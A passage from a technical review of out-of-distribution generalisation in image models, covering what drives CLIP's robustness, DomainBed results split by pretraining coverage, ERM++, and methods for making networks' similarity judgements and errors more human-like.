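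Pretraining moves models off the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy only for some shifts. On the satellite images of FMoW, networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate on both test sets but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the camera-trap pictures of iWildCam, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet helps networks handle varied viewpoints, which is useful for new cameras but not for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

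### Which part of CLIP's training matters

Under several distribution shifts, CLIP is much more accurate than ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy. Ordinary ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a replication of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP models lose about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

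Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same, which ruled out the number of images as the cause of differences in robustness. To test whether captions were the cause, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with their class labels. Both networks had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP.

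They then took 15 million captioned Flickr images and trained a network on them with almost no use of language, first on the images alone and then on 1.7 million class labels, which they assigned by searching the captions for class names. The network scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and 18.8 on average under shift, against 37.9 and 19.9 for a CLIP model trained on the same collection, so its effective robustness was similar. Changing the prompts did no more for effective robustness than mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive losses gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet.

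By elimination, the distribution of the training images is the main cause. Fang and colleagues describe the better distribution as more diverse, but their experiments do not show which property of it matters. Models may learn more general features from a varied collection, or the collection may contain more sketches and paintings.

### Removing images that resemble the test set

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP without images like those in the test set to separate these possibilities. They first looked for near-duplicates of ImageNet-Sketch images, and found them for 3.1 per cent of the images in LAION, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35 per cent on sketches with no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69 per cent on those with a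 duplicate.

They then removed the 8.3 million images, out of about 201 million in LAION, that were more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet was. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. The line for ImageNet models predicts about 14 per cent at this network's ImageNet accuracy, so its effective robustness was still about 31 points. They concluded that similar images alone could not explain CLIP's performance.

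However, the training set still contained many drawings. Removing close matches to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of other subjects, from which a network can still learn how sketches look. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a follow-up also led by Mayilvahanan, estimates that at least 6.4 per cent of a similarly pruned collection consisted of renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other images with flat or simplified textures. The equivalent lower bound for ImageNet is 0.4 per cent.

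For the follow-up, the team labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand and trained classifiers to tell renditions from natural images. They used the classifiers to collect 57 million natural images, trained CLIP on them from scratch, and compared it with models trained on equally large mixtures. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on these cleaned sets.

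| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rises slightly, so the model is not worse in general. The ratio between the accuracies of the natural-only and random-image models was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, so more photographs alone would probably not close the gap. The filter had a precision of 98 per cent on validation images, which would leave about a million images of the wrong kind among the 57 million, so the true effect could be larger.

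Both results can be right if CLIP combines what it has learned about a style with what it has learned about an object. Training on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs may be enough for it to recognise a sketched dog. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) supports this in part. CLIP generalised only weakly to unseen domains and did worse than a model trained on the tested classes in the test domain. Training on other classes from that domain narrowed the difference considerably.

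### Scoring how well pretraining covered each image

The retraining studies tested CLIP without fine-tuning, whereas domain generalisation methods also train on source domains. Teterwak and colleagues asked whether pretraining still determines which target images a model gets right after that training. They first measured how similar each target image was to its nearest neighbour in LAION. This similarity predicted accuracy only weakly, even though they found exact copies of some target images in LAION. A similar image may not have taught CLIP much if its caption did not mention the object.

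They therefore measured how well CLIP matches an image I to a text T that names its correct class, such as "a photo of a dog", before any fine-tuning:

$$\text{Alignment}(I,T)=\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

The functions f_I and f_T are CLIP's image and text networks, so the score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. It is related to zero-shot accuracy, but the zero-shot label also depends on the scores for the other classes. An image that scores 0.20 for its own class and 0.18 for the next best gets the right label, while one that scores 0.25 for its own class and 0.27 for another does not. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to zero on images with very low scores and almost perfect on those with high scores.

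Teterwak and colleagues used the score to divide the five DomainBed datasets:

- **Below 0.15:** discarded, because too many labels were wrong.
- **From 0.15 to 0.21:** badly covered by pretraining (DomainBed-OOP, for "out-of-pretraining").
- **From 0.21 to 0.40:** well covered (DomainBed-IP, for "in-pretraining").
- **Above 0.40:** discarded, because these images often contain the name of the class as text.

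They chose 0.21 because accuracy starts to rise steeply there, though they call the choice somewhat subjective. "Badly covered" is also a loose description, because a low score can mean either that pretraining lacked such images or that the object is small or the scene cluttered, as when a car stands in front of a historic building. Some wrong labels also remain. In samples of 100 images with scores between 0.15 and 0.20, 12 per cent were mislabelled on OfficeHome and 23 per cent on TerraIncognita.

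### Results on the two sets

Every method was trained on all the source images, and only the target images were split. The table shows average accuracy in per cent across the five datasets. The last row is a reference model trained on 80 per cent of every domain, including the target, and tested on the rest.

| Method | Well covered | Badly covered | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
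| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| Trained on all domains | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Training methods clearly help, even where pretraining was weak. On images that pretraining covered poorly, CLIPood scores 10.1 points above ERM. MIRO, an older method that protects pretrained features, matches CLIPood on these images when combined with MPA's weight averaging. CORAL, which enforces agreement between source domains, scores below ERM on both well-covered and poorly covered images.

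Much of the gain over ERM on well-covered images comes from avoiding the 7.9-point drop in CLIP's accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning causes. On PACS, even CLIPood corrected only 70 of CLIP's errors on well-covered images and introduced 179 new ones. On badly covered images, it corrected 62 and introduced 15.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and largely fail to learn new general ones from the source data. This may be too strong, because in their results CLIPood improves on CLIP before fine-tuning by 9.0 points on badly covered images and 5.7 on well-covered ones, so it does seem to learn something from the source images that it did not learn in pretraining. Part of the 9.0-point gain may be a selection effect, because the split selects images on which this particular CLIP did poorly, and almost any change to the network would correct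 some of those errors.

The remaining gap is also much larger on badly covered images, where CLIPood trails the model trained on all domains by 18.7 points, compared with 6.3 on the well-covered set. Badly covered images are harder for every model, but CLIPood's accuracy drops by 27.6 points between the two sets, while that of the model trained on all domains drops by 15.2. Two other pretrained models, OpenAI's CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, also did far worse on the badly covered images of PACS and OfficeHome.

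### TerraIncognita as the outlier

The camera-trap dataset contributes the most to both gaps. On the other four, CLIPood trails the model trained on all domains by an average of only 0.4 points on images that pretraining covered well and 7.6 points on images it covered badly.

On TerraIncognita, however, most of the extra mistakes CLIPood makes, compared with the model trained on all cameras, are on images that CLIP had matched fairly well to their labels. Judging by how the scores average, nearly nine tenths of the images are in this well-covered group. CLIPood gets 63.5 per cent of them right, and the model trained on all cameras gets 93.4 per cent. On badly covered images the scores are 19.9 and 83.2 per cent. That gap is wider, but the group is too small to account for most of the extra mistakes.

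Teterwak and colleagues note that alignment scores within the well-covered set are lower for TerraIncognita (about 0.26) than for datasets such as PACS (about 0.28). This can't be the main reason CLIPood trails the reference model by so much on TerraIncognita, because DomainNet's scores are about as low and CLIPood trails by only 2.7 points there. The reference model may also have an unfair advantage. TerraIncognita's fixed cameras photograph the same scenes repeatedly, so a random split probably puts pictures from a single animal's visit in both the training and test sets.

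Pretraining on web images helps least on this dataset. *SHED* reports an average of 33.4 per cent for CLIP without fine-tuning, ranging from 23.4 per cent at the hardest camera to 51.2 at the easiest. ERM with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 scores about 47 per cent. Training on the source cameras with CLIPood adds about 25 points, far more than it adds on any other dataset.

### A stronger version of ordinary training

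Better scores can also come from running ordinary training more carefully. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept the ERM loss and changed most of what surrounds it:

1. Start from better pretrained weights. For a ResNet-50, these come from ImageNet training with strong augmentation, and for a ViT-B, from DINOv2.
2. Train the new final layer alone for several hundred steps, then the rest of the network. In a vision transformer, train only the attention layers.
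3. Continue until accuracy on held-back source images stops improving, cut the learning rate to a tenth, and stop at the third such plateau.
4. Retrain for the same number of steps with the held-back source images included.
5. Average the weights along the run.

With a ResNet-50, ERM++ raised average accuracy from 64.2 to 68.9 per cent. Using the held-back images accounts for 1.2 of these points, almost all from DomainNet. This result counts against the strongest form of the rival explanation, because the network was never trained on a large collection of web images. ERM++ also scores a point more than GMoE, which averages 67.9 per cent, even though ERM++ uses an older backbone and no experts. Special losses add less to ERM++ than to plain ERM. MIRO raises plain ERM by 1.7 points but ERM++ by only 0.5.

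The result with a vision transformer is harder to interpret. ERM++ scored 78.6 per cent starting from DINOv2, while ERM scored 61.1 starting from OpenAI's CLIP, so the 17.5-point gap reflects both better training and different pretraining. On TerraIncognita, ERM++ reached 67.4 per cent, well above CLIPood's 58.5 with public CLIP, so the weakness on camera-trap images may be partly specific to CLIP. MoE², which uses a frozen CLIP backbone, scores 78.1 per cent, slightly below the 78.6 of ERM++ with DINOv2.

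A cleaner comparison would vary the starting weights, the architecture and the loss separately. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, did this for motion-sensor data in more than 410,000 runs. Alternative losses rarely beat ERM consistently, better starting weights helped only in some settings, and changing the architecture alone gave the clearest gains. Motion signals differ from photographs, so this ranking may not carry over to vision.

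### Harder tests for CLIP

Son and colleagues, who made CLIP forget DomainNet, argue that the standard benchmarks are too easy for it. They measured the distances between domains and found that domains within the same benchmark cluster together. As a harder test, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and evaluated it on 33 other datasets, scoring each for how unfamiliar its images and class names are relative to ImageNet. The more unfamiliar the dataset, the less fine-tuning improved on CLIP's original accuracy, with a correlation of −0.76.

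Unfamiliar class names account for much of this pattern. The correlation was −0.61 with the text part of the score and −0.10 with the image part. The test therefore combines domain shift with new classes, whereas DomainBed keeps the classes fixed.

The CLIP-DCA experiments also suggest one reason agreement losses do poorly with CLIP. Forcing the image network to ignore domains gave lower accuracy than standard fine-tuning, perhaps because it erased useful pretrained features. CLIP-DCA instead trains the network to recognise image styles, using 4,096 generated pictures in 512 styles, but keeps that information out of the final classification. It outperformed other fine-tuning methods on the less familiar datasets and did about as well on the rest.

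### The missing test of expert models

None of the methods that Teterwak and colleagues tested routes images or patches to experts, and there seems to be no published result for an expert model on the images that pretraining covered poorly. It is therefore unknown whether experts help where pretraining was weak or only make better use of features that were already good.

Overall averages can't show how much of the progress comes from pretraining. Badly covered images make up 11 per cent of the PACS images in the two sets. A gain of ten points on them would raise the overall average by about 1.1 points, roughly the same as a gain of 1.2 points on the well-covered images alone. The experts in MoE² improve on single adapters by about one point on average, which is consistent with either case. MoE²'s lead over an ordinary mixture of adapters is largest on TerraIncognita, but most images there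 count as well covered.

If GMoE's theory is right that experts can recombine familiar parts in unfamiliar pictures, their advantage over the same backbone without experts should be at least as large on the badly covered set as on the well covered one. Testing this for MoE² would require little more than scoring its predictions, and those of the single adapters, on each set separately. MoE²'s CLIP backbone was pretrained on a larger version of LAION, so the alignment scores would ideally be recalculated for that model. GMoE's ImageNet backbone has no text network to compute the scores, so a test of GMoE would have to use the existing split.

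## Which changes make a model's errors more like a person's?

Training networks on people's responses has produced the largest measured gains in human likeness. A network's training objective and data also matter, but its size matters little. However, most of the studies behind these findings compare similarity judgements, or the parts of an image that people and networks rely on, rather than errors. Changes that make a network more human-like by these measures do not always improve its performance much in a new domain.

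### Objective, data and size

Accurate networks make few errors on clear photographs, so there are few to compare with people's errors. Similarity judgements avoid this problem. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used 1.46 million judgements that other researchers had collected from 5,301 people. For each judgement, a person saw photographs of three different objects and picked the one least like the other two.

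Of three images, the network's odd one out is the one left after pairing the two whose features have the highest cosine similarity. If the similarity is 0.7 for a cat and a dog, 0.2 for the cat and a candelabra, and 0.3 for the dog and the candelabra, the odd one out is the candelabra. Guessing would match people's choices 33 per cent of the time. Because people disagree with one another, no model could match more than about 67 per cent.

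ResNet-50s trained with different losses but otherwise identical settings differed substantially in their agreement with people. Different architectures trained with the same loss had similar agreement, even when their ImageNet accuracies were far apart. Across all models, agreement was almost unrelated to ImageNet accuracy (correlation 0.10), and the number of parameters made no visible difference.

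Among networks trained without labels, those trained with a contrastive loss agreed with people more than did those trained only to give two altered copies of an image similar features. The contrastive networks were less accurate on ImageNet.

The effect of data is harder to isolate, because models trained on larger collections often have a different loss as well. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation to each network's features, using human answers about some objects, and tested it on others. Models trained on captioned images then matched people 60 to 61.5 per cent of the time, more than ImageNet models did. So did a very large vision transformer trained to classify three billion images, which suggests that captions are not essential. But the captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images with little difference in agreement, so more images alone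 will probably not close the gap between models and people.

### Training on simulated human judgements

AligNet builds human similarity judgements into the training itself. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, argue that networks capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones. In one vision transformer, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits, because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Their method changes both the loss and the data:

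1. Take a large image network, the teacher, and fit a linear transformation that makes its odd-one-out answers match people's.
2. Group the ImageNet photographs into clusters by the teacher's adjusted features.
3. Draw ten million sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another.
4. For each set, record the probabilities the teacher gives to the three possible pairs being the most similar.
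5. Fine-tune another network, the student, to reproduce those probabilities.

The student's loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{3}p_{sk}\log\frac{p_{sk}}{q_{sk}}+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$$

B is the number of sets in a batch, and p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities for each pair. The last term keeps the weights θ close to their pretrained values θ*, for much the same reason that MIRO protects pretrained features. If the teacher gives the pairs probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the student gives each one third, the set adds 0.27 to the first part of the loss. It adds nothing once the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher, and so matches the teacher's uncertainty too.

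The teacher is necessary because the human answers cover only 1,854 images. In a longer preprint with the same title, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report that fine-tuning students directly on those answers nearly always made them worse at classifying ImageNet images from one example per class.

The preprint also includes a control in which the teacher had not been adjusted to human answers. The table shows how often, in per cent, each network chose the same odd one out as people.

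| Network | Before fine-tuning | Unadjusted teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 40.6 | 47.0 | 62.1 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels or captions | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B, trained to match images and captions | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |

Copying a better network accounts for about half of the gain for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B, while the human answers account for all of the gain for DINOv2. A further experiment used the same-class image pairs on which the two kinds of student disagreed most. All 49 participants gave higher similarity ratings to the pairs that the AligNet student treated as more alike.

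The gains carried over to new data from 473 people. AligNet students matched the majority answer on sets of three very different objects 66 to 69 per cent of the time, while a single person matched the majority of the others 62 per cent of the time. A model that predicts the typical answer can beat individuals, who each have their own quirks, so the higher score does not make the students more human than people.

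### Does human-like similarity improve OOD accuracy?

AligNet helps models generalise under some shifts, but it helps least with changes of style. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each network and trained a new final layer. AligNet improved every network on BREEDS, a benchmark where a model might learn the class "dog" from Dalmatians and be tested on poodles. They also found gains of up to 9.5 points on the hard natural photographs of ImageNet-A.

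According to the preprint, the average gain was 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, but only 1.8 on the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C and 1.4 on the paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet-R. SigLIP models became slightly worse on the latter two. Muttenthaler and colleagues do not expect the method to help when corruption or artistic style causes the mistake. This suggests it would help little on benchmarks like PACS and DomainNet, where the images differ mainly in style.

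The AligNet paper also describes the method's gains as comparable to those of methods designed for robustness, but the comparison relies on scores published elsewhere. An ordinary ViT-B scores 34.3 per cent on ImageNet-C there, and the paper's ViT-B with AligNet scores 72.3. AligNet's average gain is 1.8 points, so it is unlikely to have caused most of that difference. SigLIP with AligNet has the highest score on ImageNet-R, at 81.4 per cent, but SigLIP did at least as well on that benchmark without AligNet.

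It is also unclear how much of the OOD gain comes from human judgements, because the OOD comparisons show only the networks before and after AligNet. When networks had to learn classes from a single example, the unadjusted teacher produced much of the improvement, and the adjusted teacher did better in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset. The teacher also improved on BREEDS after AligNet training, which is some evidence that the human judgements contribute, since a network can't gain much by copying itself.

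### Relying on the same parts of the image

A network can recognise an object correctly from cues no person would use, such as the grass around a cow. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, using maps from an online game in which players revealed the parts of a picture that they thought would help a partner recognise the object. The larger collection of maps, ClickMe, covers 196,499 ImageNet images.

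For each network, Fel and colleagues computed how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the output. They correlated this map with the human map and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between two groups of people. None of the 84 networks scored above 38 per cent. Among the more accurate networks, scores fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8 per cent on ImageNet, scored only 22 per cent.

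Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty for relying on different regions:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\lVert\big[z(P_i(g))\big]^+-\big[z(P_i(h))\big]^+\Big\rVert_2+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

L_CE is the cross-entropy, g is the network's map and h is the human map. P_i shrinks and blurs a map to the i-th of N scales, so the penalty compares both details and broad regions. z rescales a map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero.

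Suppose a picture of a cow has four regions: face, body, grass and sky. People's clicks give them values of 9, 3, 0 and 0, and the network's map gives them 2, 2, 8 and 0. After rescaling, only the face remains in the human map, at 1.63, and only the grass in the network's, at 1.67. The penalty at this scale is 2.33. A network map of 90, 30, 0 and 0 would have no penalty, because the penalty depends only on the relative values of the regions.

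This method changes both the loss and the data, since the penalty needs the human maps. Images without a map contribute only to the ordinary loss. Harmonising a vision transformer raised its agreement with people from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and its ImageNet accuracy was also 4 per cent higher. Fel and colleagues checked that their training recipe alone did not raise the accuracy of a ResNet-50 or an older convolutional network above the published figures. They mention no such check for the transformer, so its gain in accuracy may come partly from the recipe.

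A second experiment tested behaviour more directly by giving 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1 and 100 per cent of its important pixels visible. The harmonised transformer's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels in a more human way than the ordinary transformer's, although nobody had trained it to do this. However, the test favours harmonised networks, because the visible pixels were those that players of a similar game had marked as important.

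A model that relies on the animal instead of its surroundings should do better at a new camera location. But these accuracy results are for ImageNet itself, so they do not show whether harmonising a model helps in a new domain.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the images a network learns from, and with them the objective. At each step, it looks for the small change δ to the pixels that raises the loss most, and trains on the altered image:

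$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training looks for the worst small change to the image, much as SAM looks for the worst small change to the weights. The usual limit for ImageNet is a change of at most 4 in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. People barely notice such changes, so we might expect a network that ignores them to classify images more as people do.

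Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images made to divide networks. They took four adversarially trained classifiers, two convolutional and two transformers, and had an image generator search for a picture x that one network would put in class A and another in class B:

$$L(x)=-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

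If both networks give their assigned class a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the loss is 4.6, so the search favours images on which both networks are confident in their assigned classes. There were three images for each combination of the six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people each judged 168 images, choosing between the two classes, so every image had ten answers.

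The four networks agreed with people on 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the images made to target them. The average had to be 50 per cent, because the two networks behind each image disagree and every human answer matches exactly one of them, but no network scored far above or below it. In the researchers' simulation, a network scored about 86 per cent when people's choices followed its probabilities. The majority of the other nine answers predicted a person's choice at least 85 per cent of the time, so people were not guessing. Even on images where all ten people agreed, no network did clearly better than chance.

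Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the images, give a fairer estimate of the general gap between models and people. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is 50 per cent, so the classifiers were a little over halfway from chance to human agreement. More robust classifiers did not agree with people detectably more often.

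Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinary classifiers, so their experiment can't show whether adversarial training helped. It probably helps to some extent. In earlier work they cite, which used tiny images, people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

The effect of adversarial training on OOD accuracy depends on the shift. It raised a ViT-B's accuracy from 32.8 to 50.7 per cent on ImageNet-R but lowered it from 11.3 to 8.8 per cent on ImageNet-A, according to published scores that the AligNet preprint reproduces. AligNet has nearly the opposite profile, with its largest gains on ImageNet-A.

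### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers learn the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier instead learns how probable the image is for each label, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

An ordinary network can stop learning about cows once the grass around them is enough to tell them from the other classes. A generative network has to model the whole image, including the horns and legs, because modelling any part poorly lowers the probability it assigns to the image. Reznik and colleagues suggest that this might also constrain the network's behaviour on unusual images, about which ordinary and adversarial training provide little information.

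Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) report that text-to-image generators used as classifiers have a human-like shape bias, near-human OOD accuracy and errors that correspond strongly with people's. However, these generators differ from an ImageNet classifier in their data as well as their loss, since they learn from captioned images. The captioned data may explain part of the effect, because CLIP, which also learns from captioned images but is not a generator, has a higher shape bias than a standard ResNet-50.

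Better evidence that the training objective matters comes from an earlier study of handwritten digits and tiny photographs. Reznik and colleagues report that generative and partly generative classifiers predicted people's answers in that study better than the purely discriminative ones tested. They consider it an open question whether this would hold for the category boundaries of ImageNet-scale models.

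### Convolutional networks, transformers and experts

Architecture seems to matter more for errors on distorted images than for similarity judgements on clear ones. Xu and colleagues divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other, so a model with an agreement of 0.3 where people reach 0.5 would score 0.6. Convolutional networks lost their lead over vision transformers as the distortions grew stronger, and they had no lead under mild blur.

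Xu and colleagues also compared how each model's agreement with people varied from one distortion to the next. This pattern was more similar among models from the same broad family than between families, especially under strong distortions. Versions of CLIP with a convolutional image network were closer to people under mild distortions than under strong ones, much like convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. This suggests that some of the pattern comes from the architecture, although they leave open how much comes from training.

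Results on images that Reznik and colleagues designed to make other networks disagree also slightly favour convolutional networks. ResNet-101 agreed with people more often than either transformer, although it was the least robust of the four networks. Its training recipe was also different, so the architecture may not be the reason.

Neither study included a mixture of experts. The main accuracy tests of GMoE, MoE² and MESSI compare predictions with the correct labels, so they can't show whether the remaining errors are human-like. Some commercial systems that researchers have compared with people may contain experts, but without a matching version that has none, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of routing. Knowing which images or object properties individual experts respond to doesn't show whether a model's errors are human-like either, because the final answer depends on the whole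 network.

A useful test would show the same unfamiliar images, such as sketches, to people, GMoE and GMoE's vision transformer without experts. It would measure whether adding experts raises the model's error consistency with people, and whether its wrong labels match theirs more often. Because error consistency is noisy, the test would need at least a thousand images. It would also need a version of GMoE with random routing, to separate the effect of learned routing from that of extra parameters.

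A more specific experiment, based on GMoE's theory, would be to hide parts of elephant pictures and compare GMoE's errors with people's. If its experts recognise elephants by trunks and ears, as people presumably do, hiding those parts should make both misclassify the same pictures. Hiding an equally large patch of skin or background should cause far fewer errors in both.
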